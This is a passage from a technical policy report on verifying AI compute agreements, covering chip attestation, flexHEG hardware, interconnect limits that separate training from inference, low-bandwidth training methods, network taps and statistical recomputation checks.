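Every chip in these studies came from Nvidia. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei make accelerators with different designs and telemetry, so a verifier would need to make new recordings and measure error rates again for each company's chips. It would be hard to leave Huawei's chips out of an agreement between the United States and China.

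## Can a chip be trusted to report on its own work?

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on readings from the chip, whose owner may be trying to deceive the verifier. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity, configuration or activity, could make such readings harder to fake. The timed challenges used to check location are a simple case, since the signature confirms which chip answered. Fuller attestation also covers the chip's firmware and settings.

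### How attestation works

Nvidia publishes few details of its system, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works from messages intercepted between an H100 GPU and its software. The system relies heavily on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same hash.

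If a verifier wanted attestation from a chip at the example site, the process would go roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into tiny fuses in the chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the chip starts up, permanent code in the hardware begins a chain of checks, in which each piece of firmware must have a valid signature before it can run.
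3. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and settings, known as measurements. It mixes some of them with its secret key to create a second key for signing reports.
4. The verifier sends a new random number.
5. The chip puts that number and 64 records of its measurements into a report, then signs it.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's list of correct values.

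The random number prevents replay. Without it, the company could save a good report on Monday, install altered firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's report every day after that.

Even a fresh report describes the chip only at one moment. If the verifier always asks at nine in the morning, the company could restart the chip with different settings at ten, use it for something else all day and restore the approved settings overnight. The verifier would therefore have to ask often and at unpredictable times.

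### What current accelerators can attest

Cloud customers already use attestation to protect their data. They can encrypt files on a disk or a network, but an ordinary program has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the computer could then read it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so even the operating system can't read or change what is inside.

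*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a prototype that runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data. A rented machine starts a trusted environment and sends an attestation report to a separate service. If the report meets the customer's conditions, the service releases the key that decrypts the model.

Nvidia introduced this kind of protection for GPUs with its Hopper chips. It works with a similar feature in the CPU, which provides its own signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. On Blackwell systems it also encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers using systems with Blackwell B300 chips can confirm that these links are healthy, but can't yet attest the software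 that manages them or the routes it has set up.

| Question about a chip at the example site | Can current Nvidia attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is it a genuine Nvidia GPU? | Yes |
| Does it have approved firmware and settings? | Yes |
| What software did the CPU's trusted environment load at launch? | Yes, from the CPU's report |
| How is it connected to other GPUs? | Only partly |
| Is it training or running inference? | No, unless the attested software allows only one of them |
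| What is the work for? | No |

Google has a comparable system for its own accelerators. Its Titan security chip identifies the server and measures its firmware and configuration, according to dotmagazine (2026).

An H100 can run the same firmware whether it is training a model or serving a chatbot, so the GPU's report would be the same in both cases. The CPU's report could reveal more. A verifier that had approved a particular inference program could require the report to include that program's hash. If the program also reported a hash of the weights it loaded, the verifier could check which model was running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using trusted environments to produce credible records of how a model was trained.

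However, this works only if the approved program can't load other code later. A program that accepts any instructions from its user would produce the same hash whatever it went on to do. The verifier would have to examine the program closely and approve each update, and AI companies change their software often.

Trusted environments are also designed to protect a customer from the owner of the computer, which is not what a verifier needs. At the example site, the company is both customer and owner, and the verifier is the outsider. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's security model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its internal wiring. That exclusion may be reasonable for a bank renting GPUs from a reputable cloud company, but a government hiding a training run would have the chips in its own building and plenty of time to attack them.

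### Protecting the readings

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of cheater. One is a cloud customer, who controls its own programs but not the underlying machine, so the cloud company can collect telemetry without the customer's help. The other is an operator that owns the hardware and controls all its software, like the company at the example site. A verifier would need three protections to trust this operator's telemetry.

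The first is a tamper-resistant path for reading the chip's counters, since the operator's software could otherwise forge them.

The verifier also needs the readings to be signed with a key rooted in the hardware, so that nobody can substitute readings from a permitted job. The signed data should include fresh random numbers, or the operator could record an hour of ordinary inference and play it back during training.

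Finally, the monitoring software needs secure boot, with attestation of its code and the classifier's weights. Otherwise, the operator could swap in a version that labels everything as inference.

Current chips have some of the necessary parts, including signed firmware and hardware keys. But Nvidia's attestation report records hashes of components such as firmware, not a history of power and utilisation, so a verifier can't use it in place of protected telemetry.

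The chips also have more detailed counters that a verifier might use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an analysis in which the research organisation RAND found counters for FLOP, memory accesses and network traffic already present on the H100. A manufacturer could adapt these for governance and add a limit set by a licence. A signed FLOP count would be much better than an estimate based on electricity use, but it still wouldn't identify the type of work, because training and inference can use the same total FLOP.

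### Hardware designed for verification

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys four uses for trustworthy hardware. Such hardware could report properties of training and inference, such as the amount of computation; show how many accelerators are connected; show where they are; or require a licence before a chip runs. Some of these uses might need only new firmware or drivers, but one open problem the survey lists is protecting the hardware against physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, potentially including states.

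The most ambitious proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The design would seal each accelerator, or a small group of them, in an enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check the work against agreed rules.

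The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records and sign a statement, for example that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The verifier would learn whether training stayed under the limit, but not the exact total, the data or the weights. If somebody tried to open an enclosure, the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the accelerator by blowing fuses inside it.

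The proposal doesn't require anyone to trust the accelerator. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes in and out of the accelerator. It could replace the network card that connects the accelerator to the rest of the cluster, which other companies might be able to do without waiting for Nvidia to redesign its chips. The guarantee processor would have an open design, so each side's engineers could examine it, and all parties would monitor its manufacture.

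The same processor could enforce rules as well as check them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could require a firmware update every three months or so and stop the accelerator if the update didn't arrive. The interval would be adjustable, and control could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. But a government that could block updates could shut down another country's data centres, so a state might accept a device that reports on its chips and still refuse one that can turn them off.

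Parts of this system exist. Nvidia sells GPUs with attestation and encrypted links, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee processor that measures power from outside an accelerator. A full flexHEG is still a proposal. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the think tank Institute for Progress, calls for a publicly backed research programme to develop the technology.

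Even a finished design would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all leading accelerators, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, frontier developers could keep using unprotected chips until sometime between late 2030 and the end of 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also predicts partial coverage for years, although retrofits might provide some of the functions sooner.

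### Why rival states might not trust the hardware

With attestation, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer instead of the operator. Nvidia creates the keys, signs the firmware, supplies the list of correct measurements, and keeps much of the design secret. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million positions in the part of the H100 that holds its control registers while the chip's protected mode was on. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia hasn't published a full explanation of what those positions do. This makes it hard for an outsider to rule out a back door, though it doesn't show that one exists.

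In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". If China were checking an American data centre, it would have to assume that the US government could order Nvidia to sign false reports. An American inspector checking Huawei chips would have the same worry about the Chinese government.

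An open design would help with part of this problem, but each side would also need to know that the factory had built exactly that design. Chipmakers add traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity, a process called doping. Cankaya describes research in which small changes to the doping created a hidden fault without adding any circuits or altering their layout. Such a fault is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) add two other possibilities, a malicious circuit bought from an outside supplier and a substitute piece of silicon inside the chip's package. A software update can't fix any of these three problems.

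*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* reviews existing defences and concludes that none is sufficient by itself. It finds a combination of them more promising, with the strictest checks for the most important chips and neutral bodies to carry them out. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on processors that two rival states can both trust, and proposes relying instead on network taps and on separate computers that each side trusts.

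Nuclear arms control partly supports Cankaya's pessimism. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. A radiation detector could help, but its full readings would reveal design secrets. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to build "information barriers", devices that take the readings and display only a pass or a fail. Both sides have to trust such a device, the owner to leak nothing else and the inspector to sho​w a result the owner hasn't rigged.

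Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reported that after almost thirty years, no device for nuclear weapons inspection had satisfied both sides. They built one around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers could not have planned to sabotage an inspection device that did not yet exist. In tests with a mock warhead and small radioactive sources, the device could detect subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes.

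An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, or 19 million times as many as the 6502. A guarantee processor could be far simpler than an H100, but it would have to handle encryption and fast network traffic, so it couldn't be nearly as simple as the 6502.

Inspectors have also had little practice in checking electronics for tampering. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that under New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty, inspectors mostly tested whether their radiation detectors worked. The published version (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a challenge-and-response test that could check several parts of a device at once. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

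The nuclear comparison may be somewhat too pessimistic. A warhead's design is an unusually sensitive secret, and a chip agreement could tolerate a few undetected violations if they were too small to matter. But the comparison is still good reason to doubt that two rivals would quickly agree on a trusted chip.

### Guards, seals and the risk of getting caught

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken commercial trusted execution environments. The usual response is to make such access difficult and easy to notice. Guards and cameras could watch the servers, and each accelerator could be in an enclosure that shows visible damage if opened. Petrie and Aarne argue that such evidence is enough for verification, provided nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. An enclosure that disables the chip when opened is necessary only if the agreement must also prevent future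 misuse.

Suppose the company at the example site opened 800 of its 10,000 enclosures, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, and an inspector later examined 50 chosen at random. The chance that all 50 would be intact is about

0.92^50 ≈ 0.015,

so the inspector would have a better than 98% chance of finding at least one that the company had opened. This assumes that the damage is always recognisable and that the company can't repair it before the inspection.

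Random inspections are much less useful against a fault present from the start. If a factory put the same hidden weakness into every chip, all 10,000 enclosures would be intact and all the chips would look alike. A software attack could also leave the seals untouched.

Cankaya adds that a state cheating on an agreement would want to keep it secret, so a check can deter it without being perfect. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

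chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

Suppose a secret training run would bring a government 10 hypothetical units of benefit, and exposure would bring it 50 units of harm. A chance of detection above 20% would then be enough to deter it, which is a good reason to combine several imperfect checks. The deterrent is weaker if the government can practise in private on identical equipment until it is confident of evading detection, a risk that Cankaya acknowledges.

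A company is usually a weaker opponent than a state. It can hire good engineers, but it normally can't order a chip factory to alter its products or a manufacturer to hand over signing keys. A regulator in the same country can also send inspectors and impose fines. If an American regulator were checking an American company that had bought its chips from Nvidia, attestation could be useful evidence long before anyone solved the problem of hidden faults in silicon. If China were checking the same company under a treaty, it would have to consider that the company, Nvidia and the US government might all be working together.

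## Can a data centre be limited to inference?

A verifier could try to make training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Training one large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, whereas a chatbot service can run on small groups of chips, with no communication between groups. An interconnect limit would allow fast links within each small group, called a pod, but only very slow links between pods. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code or trusting the chips.

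### Why training needs fast links

Developers split each copy of a large model over many chips, which need fast links to each other for both training and inference. Training also requires communication between copies. Each copy computes gradients on different examples, and at every step the copies average their gradients so that they all make the same weight update. In inference, each copy handles separate user requests and doesn't need to communicate with the others.

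Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the size of this difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient, each copy has to send and receive

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB

at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is about 1.3 × 10^11 bytes per second in each direction. For inference, they assume that a GPU handles 10,000 tokens per second and that each token takes two bytes. A pod of 72 GPUs then needs

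72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB per second,

so training needs roughly 100,000 times as much.

Scher and Thiergart had done a similar calculation in 2024 for Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-weight model, in pods of 128 H100s. They got 131 GB per second for training and 85 KB per second for inference. They then assumed that a cheat could cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 MB per second, and proposed a limit of one megabit (125 KB) per second. That limit would still make the cheat's training about 100 times slower. At the example site, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about eight years instead of 29 days.

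A cheat could instead spread one copy of the model over many pods, with each pod handling a few layers. The pods would then exchange intermediate results for each token. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a 125 KB/s link could carry the results for 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta's training run processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

However, the limit doesn't stop a pod from training a model by itself. A pod of 128 chips like those at the example site would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP but only 23 days to reach 10^23. As with the size limit for exempt clusters, the maximum pod size would have to shrink as chips get faster.

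### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. When they trained language models across both servers, 2–3 GB per second passed between them. Text inference averaged about 10 KB per second. They chose a limit of 1 MB per second, and all their inference stayed below it once the model had loaded. Image generation came closest, with peaks of about 700 KB per second. Video generation produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

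The servers in the image test received only one request every two seconds. A 72-GPU pod with many customers would probably produce far more images and exceed the limit. Even for text, the limit of 1 MB per second is below the 1.4 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate a 72-GPU pod needs. They say their threshold is specific to their models and cluster, and a real one would have to depend on the pod's size and declared work.

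They also tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, a training method that needs little communication. The two servers trained separately for 500 steps at a time, then averaged their weight changes. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a burst of 150–200 MB per second.

A physical limit would have made the bursts impossible, and sending 100 GB would have taken about 28 hours. But this was a basic version of DiLoCo. If the same data could be compressed a hundredfold, sending it would take 17 minutes.

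Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other weaknesses. Their monitor was software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily have falsified its readings. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a short burst could escape one alarm, although another alarm counted the total data sent each hour. The limit can't be used to tell one model from another. It may also do little against LoRA, which changes few weights, or against reinforcement learning, in which much of the computation is inference.

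A device on the cable would be harder to falsify than software. It would only have to count bytes, so the operator could still encrypt the traffic. The verifier would still have to rule out hidden connections, for which Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, surprise inspections and a metal cage around each pod to block radio signals. They rate the approach highly feasible within two years. The experiment doesn't add much independent support for that rating, since it used only four chips and Scher supervised it.

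### Can newer training methods fit through the limit?

Researchers are working to reduce the communication that training needs, mostly so that distant data centres can share a job. Google DeepMind's latest version of DiLoCo lets groups of chips keep training while updates travel between them. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation with eight data centres in which the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. The team also trained a real model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second.

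*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that its method trained models with up to 9 billion weights to about the same quality as ordinary training. Sending each weight change as a 4-bit number did almost no harm, but using 2 bits raised the model's loss by 32%.

Others have trained models over slower links. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes a system, DiLoCoX, that trained a model with 107 billion weights over links of 1 gigabit per second. In tests on much smaller models, *SPICE* (2026) kept training speed nearly constant as bandwidth fell from 10 gigabits per second to 1. But even 1 gigabit per second is 1,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit.

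*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the most worrying result for an interconnect limit. Participants trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join, and the project rewarded participants for the computing they contributed. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold in EU law. The model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in the normal way on nearly twice as much text.

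Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the largest one in 64 of its changes, using 2 bits for each. This shrank each update more than 146-fold, to about 2 GB. Each participant also kept a running total of the changes it hadn't sent and included that in later rounds.

Suppose the example site used this method with pods of 128 chips. In one round, a participant processed about 11.8 million tokens, which takes

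6 × 72 billion × 11.8 million ≈ 5 × 10^18 FLOP,

or about 100 seconds of a pod's time. Sending the 2 GB update would take 33 minutes at 1 MB per second and 4.4 hours at one megabit per second. Even before the pod downloads anyone else's update, communication would take 20 times as long as computation under the looser limit and 160 times as long under the stricter one.

To keep up, the pod would have to send 20 MB per second, close to the 13 MB that Scher and Thiergart allowed for in 2024. Their limit is therefore still effective against this method, but it leaves little margin for further progress in training methods. If the pods could exchange equally small updates every 500 steps instead of every 30, sending them at 1 MB per second would take slightly longer than the computation, and sending them at 1 megabit per second would take about ten times as long as the computation. The evidence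 that this would work is mixed. Scher and Thiergart cite one study in which exchanging updates every 500 steps did not harm a model with 150 million weights, and another in which it harmed a model with 1.1 billion.

A verifier could respond by tightening the limit. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits for each token of text but think compression could reduce that to less than one bit, so honest users might manage with a much slower link. They think training is unlikely ever to need as little communication as inference. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, sees no fundamental reason why it couldn't, because the useful information in a batch of text may be much smaller than the text. Recent results somewhat favour Clymer's view, though nobody has yet trained a frontier model over links this slow. An agreement would be safer if it required a yearly review of the limit.

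### Wiping the memory

A prohibited model takes a long time to pass through a slow link, so a verifier could also erase it before it is complete. Clymer describes one way to do this:

1. The verifier sends the chips a seed, a short number from which a program can generate a huge amount of random-looking data.
2. The chips fill their memory with this data, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The verifier asks for randomly chosen pieces and allows too little time to generate them afresh, so a chip can answer only if it has really stored them.
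4. The operator reloads the approved model over a fast link.

At 100 KB per second, even a small 3 GB model would take more than eight hours to arrive. If the verifier wiped the memory every few minutes, the model would never be complete.

But the wipe has to be extremely thorough. A hundred modern GPUs have about 19 TB of memory, and someone could hide a 1 GB model in 0.005% of it. Clymer thinks such a thorough wipe may be impractical because outsiders can't inspect the firmware that controls some of the memory.

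Frequent wipes would also inconvenience honest operators. Reloading DeepSeek-R1 at two bytes per weight would take about 27 seconds over a 400-gigabit link, or 9% of the time if wipes came every five minutes. Filling and checking the memory would take additional time, and the server would lose its stored work on every conversation in progress.

### Chips that are bad at training

An operator who leaves an agreement can reconnect the cables. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues proposed a version that would be harder to undo, the "fixed set", in which the manufacturer tightly connects a small number of chips and makes it hard to network them with others. This would apply only to new chips, while Scher and Thiergart's version works on existing ones.

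A manufacturer could also make the chip itself unsuitable for training. Writing an answer takes little computation and a lot of memory, whereas training takes a lot of both. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) argues that ordinary GPUs have too much computing power and too little memory for writing answers. *SPAD* (2025) proposes separate chips for reading prompts and for writing answers. Companies might therefore buy chips that are poor at training simply to save money. But they would still need chips for reading prompts, and reading prompts resembles training.

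*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) goes much further and proposes building a model's weights into the circuits. Such a chip could not train that model, and a verifier who trusted the factory would also know which model it was running. But the owner would need new chips for each new model, and AI companies release several a year.

A chip that is merely better at inference offers much less assurance than one that can only do inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes the chip as optimised for inference, but also reports that the Chinese company Tencent installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

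Limits on chips' links have also failed before. The 2022 US export rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, which Gregory Allen called a degraded H100 in testimony to the House science committee. DeepSeek used H800s to train the 671-billion-weight model on which R1 is based. The interconnect threshold was 600 GB per second, about 600,000 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit, so this failure is weak evidence about whether a strict limit would work.

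Chip designers adapt to whatever a rule measures. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* found that designs within the US limits could still generate answers 27% faster than an existing restricted chip. It recommends that policymakers base rules on a chip's internal architecture.

One way to limit a chip to inference is to slow down particular parts of it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an A100 with adjustable limits on its memory system. Making the L2 cache, a shared store of data, eight times slower to respond cut the speed of writing answers by 80% but hardly affected reading prompts. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its capacity slowed prompt reading but hardly affected writing answers. A chip can therefore run one kind of AI work slowly and another at close to normal speed. But Ma and Forzani wanted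 to restrain AI systems that misbehave, and they tested only inference. A limit aimed at training might well slow prompt reading too.

### The cost to legitimate users

Small pods make inference more expensive. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites measurements of the same Nvidia chip running DeepSeek-R1 in two systems. Each GPU produced 941 tokens per second in a server with 8 GPUs and 4,130 in a rack with 72. An agreement that allowed only 8-GPU pods could therefore require more than four times as many chips for the same service. Larger pods would need fewer chips, but each could do more training by itself.

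A slow link also makes it hard to load a model. Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days at one megabit per second. Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch to a fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also use that time to exchange training updates, so the fast link should carry data only into the pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first loading the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that they belong to an approved model.

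The limit could slow scientific computing most, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it. In a weather simulation spread over several pods, each pod needs the latest conditions along its neighbours' edges before it can calculate the next step. Suppose two pods share an edge of 100,000 cells, with ten 64-bit numbers in each cell. Each pod has to send the other 8 MB at every step, which takes eight seconds at 1 MB per second. If the calculation takes a tenth of a second, the limit makes the forecast about 80 times slower. The limit would slow predicting the structures of millions of separate proteins much less, since each pod could work on its own proteins.

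A weather centre would therefore need either a simulation small enough for one pod or an exemption, and the exemption would create the same loophole as one for weapons simulation.

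## Can an inspector check a computation by repeating parts of it?

Power readings and slow cables can indicate what type of work a chip does, but they can't show that it ran a particular model on particular inputs. To check that, a verifier could use recomputation, which means repeating a sample of the declared computations and seeing whether the results match the prover's records. The idea goes back to a scheme for training runs that Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a language model.)

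In this scheme, the firmware on each chip pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy in a place that only the firmware can write to. The moments have to be random because an owner who could predict them could load harmless weights just before each copy. The owner also keeps a training record, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and full copies of the weights (checkpoints) from many points in the run. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the training record behind each one. To test whether a record is genuine, they start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

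Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and the company at the example site secretly trains a model with twice that much compute. Only the second half of the run is incriminating, because the company could have stopped at the limit. Spread over a year, that half would occupy about 320 of the 10,000 chips at full speed. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, inspectors would need to examine about 75 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run, according to Shavit's formula. For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that inspections would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

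The scheme needs firmware that the owner can't alter, so the verifier still has to trust the chip. It also has trouble with chips that aren't training anything. A climate model has no weights to save, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell such a job from training. Some chips would therefore be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner let the verifier monitor.

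### Why nobody can change a record later

When a chip saves the weights, the owner can give the verifier a hash of them without showing the weights to anyone. This is called a commitment. Suppose the owner also sends a hash of its activity log on 1 March, and the verifier asks for the log in June. If the owner has changed the log since March, it will no longer match the hash.

The hash reveals almost nothing about the log as long as the verifier can't guess the contents. If a record could only be "yes" or "no", the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched, so designers mix a secret random number into each record before hashing it.

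The company can commit to a false log on 1 March as easily as to a true one, but it has to decide which records to falsify before it knows which ones the verifier will check, and it can't change them afterwards.

### One request through a network tap

Cankaya's June 2026 design moves the fingerprinting off the chip. It divides a data centre into pods, each of which can communicate with the outside only through a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints all the traffic.

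1. The question enters a pod and the answer leaves it over the same link. The tap sees both, mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap computes hashes of groups of data packets. It doesn't know where one request ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre, which a splitter divides so that both sides receive the same signal. A relay run by the company removes anything that the tap might have hidden in the timing or the light.
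4. The company computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sends nothing else. It keeps the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which request.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them through a one-way link to a sealed room in the data centre.
6. The company supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to rerun the model.
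7. Three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, compare the traffic with the hashes, rerun the model and check whether the rules allowed the work.
8. If their verdicts agree, the verifier receives a minimal report. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

If the company can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, the company may have lied about the model, recorded a setting wrongly, or had a faulty machine, so the two sides have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the three sets of computers disagree, and in that case no report leaves the room.

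The reruns need fast accelerators, which somebody could have rigged. Cankaya would give the accelerators the inputs but not the recorded answer. Without that answer, a rigged accelerator can't fake a match, so it has to do the computation.

All this works only if the pods have no other way to communicate. A hidden radio or a signal on the power cable would bypass the tap. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them. Training is also harder to tap than inference because the chips exchange so much data. The verifier would have to put a whole training cluster behind one set of taps or sample the much faster links inside it.

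### What engineers have built so far

No one has built the complete system, although several parts have precedents. Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to remove hidden signals from packet headers and timing.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has done the hardware work most directly aimed at AI verification. It has compared types of tap for signal loss, reliability and delay, and has run early tests of memory wiping. It is also studying whether simple optical splitters work at the link speeds used inside AI clusters. These are component studies, and none shows that a tap could withstand an attack by a state.

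Nobody has yet built a version of the Rice device with fixed circuits, which would be harder to sabotage than a programmable one. The arrangement in which rival processors check each other's hashes still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to defeat it. It is also unclear how much of the traffic leaving an AI data centre is something other than answers to users. If much of it is, the verifier may be unable to account for everything that passes the tap.

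### How many records are enough?

If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Records checked | Chance if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A verifier needs 300 checks for a 95% chance of detecting a violation that affects 1% of records, whether the site produces a million records or a trillion.

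The example site performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If every record represents the same amount of computation, a company that falsified 0.1% of them could hide about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the 2023 US threshold for biological models. To hide a run of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to falsify about 8% of the records, and 36 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those. Sampling is therefore well suited to enforcing limits on large training runs, but it is nearly useless for finding one forbidden request among a billion, since 3,000 checks would have about a one in 330,000 chance of including it.

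The formula assumes that the prover has committed every computation to the record. If a chip does unrecorded training, or trains at an undeclared site, the verifier cannot sample that work. The verifier must also choose records at random, in a way the prover cannot predict. Each check must reliably distinguish false records from honest ones. If a check detects only half of the false records, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. If it also wrongly fails one honest record in 1,000, then 3,000 checks will produce about three false accusations.

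The reruns themselves can take little compute. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculates that rerunning 3,200 requests, averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which the example site performs in one second.

### Why reruns differ

Checks are rarely as decisive as the formula assumes, because a rerun often gives slightly different numbers. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In the 16-bit format that turns 2,048 + 1 into 2,048,

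(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

An accelerator adds up thousands of products in parallel, and the order of addition can affect the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. Most of the differences are tiny, but when two candidates for the next token have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then be completely different. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the batch size changed about 0.3–0.6% of tokens in two Llama models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

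A verifier can avoid this divergence by feeding the recorded question and answer to the model and checking, for each token, whether the model would have chosen it given the recorded text before it. This takes one forward pass, which is usually 3–5 times as efficient as generating the answer token by token.

Chatbots also choose tokens partly at random, using numbers that a program generates from a seed. A verifier with the same seed gets the same numbers, so its choices should differ from the recorded ones only because of rounding. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the verifier used the same seed.

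To decide how much difference to tolerate, the researchers ran three models on several honest combinations of GPUs and software, collecting about a million tokens from each. When the verifier scored another token higher than the recorded one, they measured the gap between the two scores. They then averaged the gaps over many tokens and looked for averages outside the honest range. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a provider that had secretly rounded the model's weights to 4 bits to save money. Subtler shortcuts typically took 1,000–5,000 tokens to detect. In one model, Qwen3-30B, the method couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the answers when several kinds of hardware counted as honest.

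One honest program also differed from the others about as much as one of the deliberate shortcuts did, and the researchers left it out of the honest range for that model. Setting a tolerance therefore partly means deciding which differences to accept, and both sides of a treaty would have to agree on it.

Providers can make the check more sensitive by saving compressed fingerprints of the model's intermediate results. With these fingerprints, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit rounding. But a match proves only that the declared model processed the text. A company could write the text with a forbidden model, then run the declared model on it and submit fingerprints that match.

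### What can hide inside a tolerance

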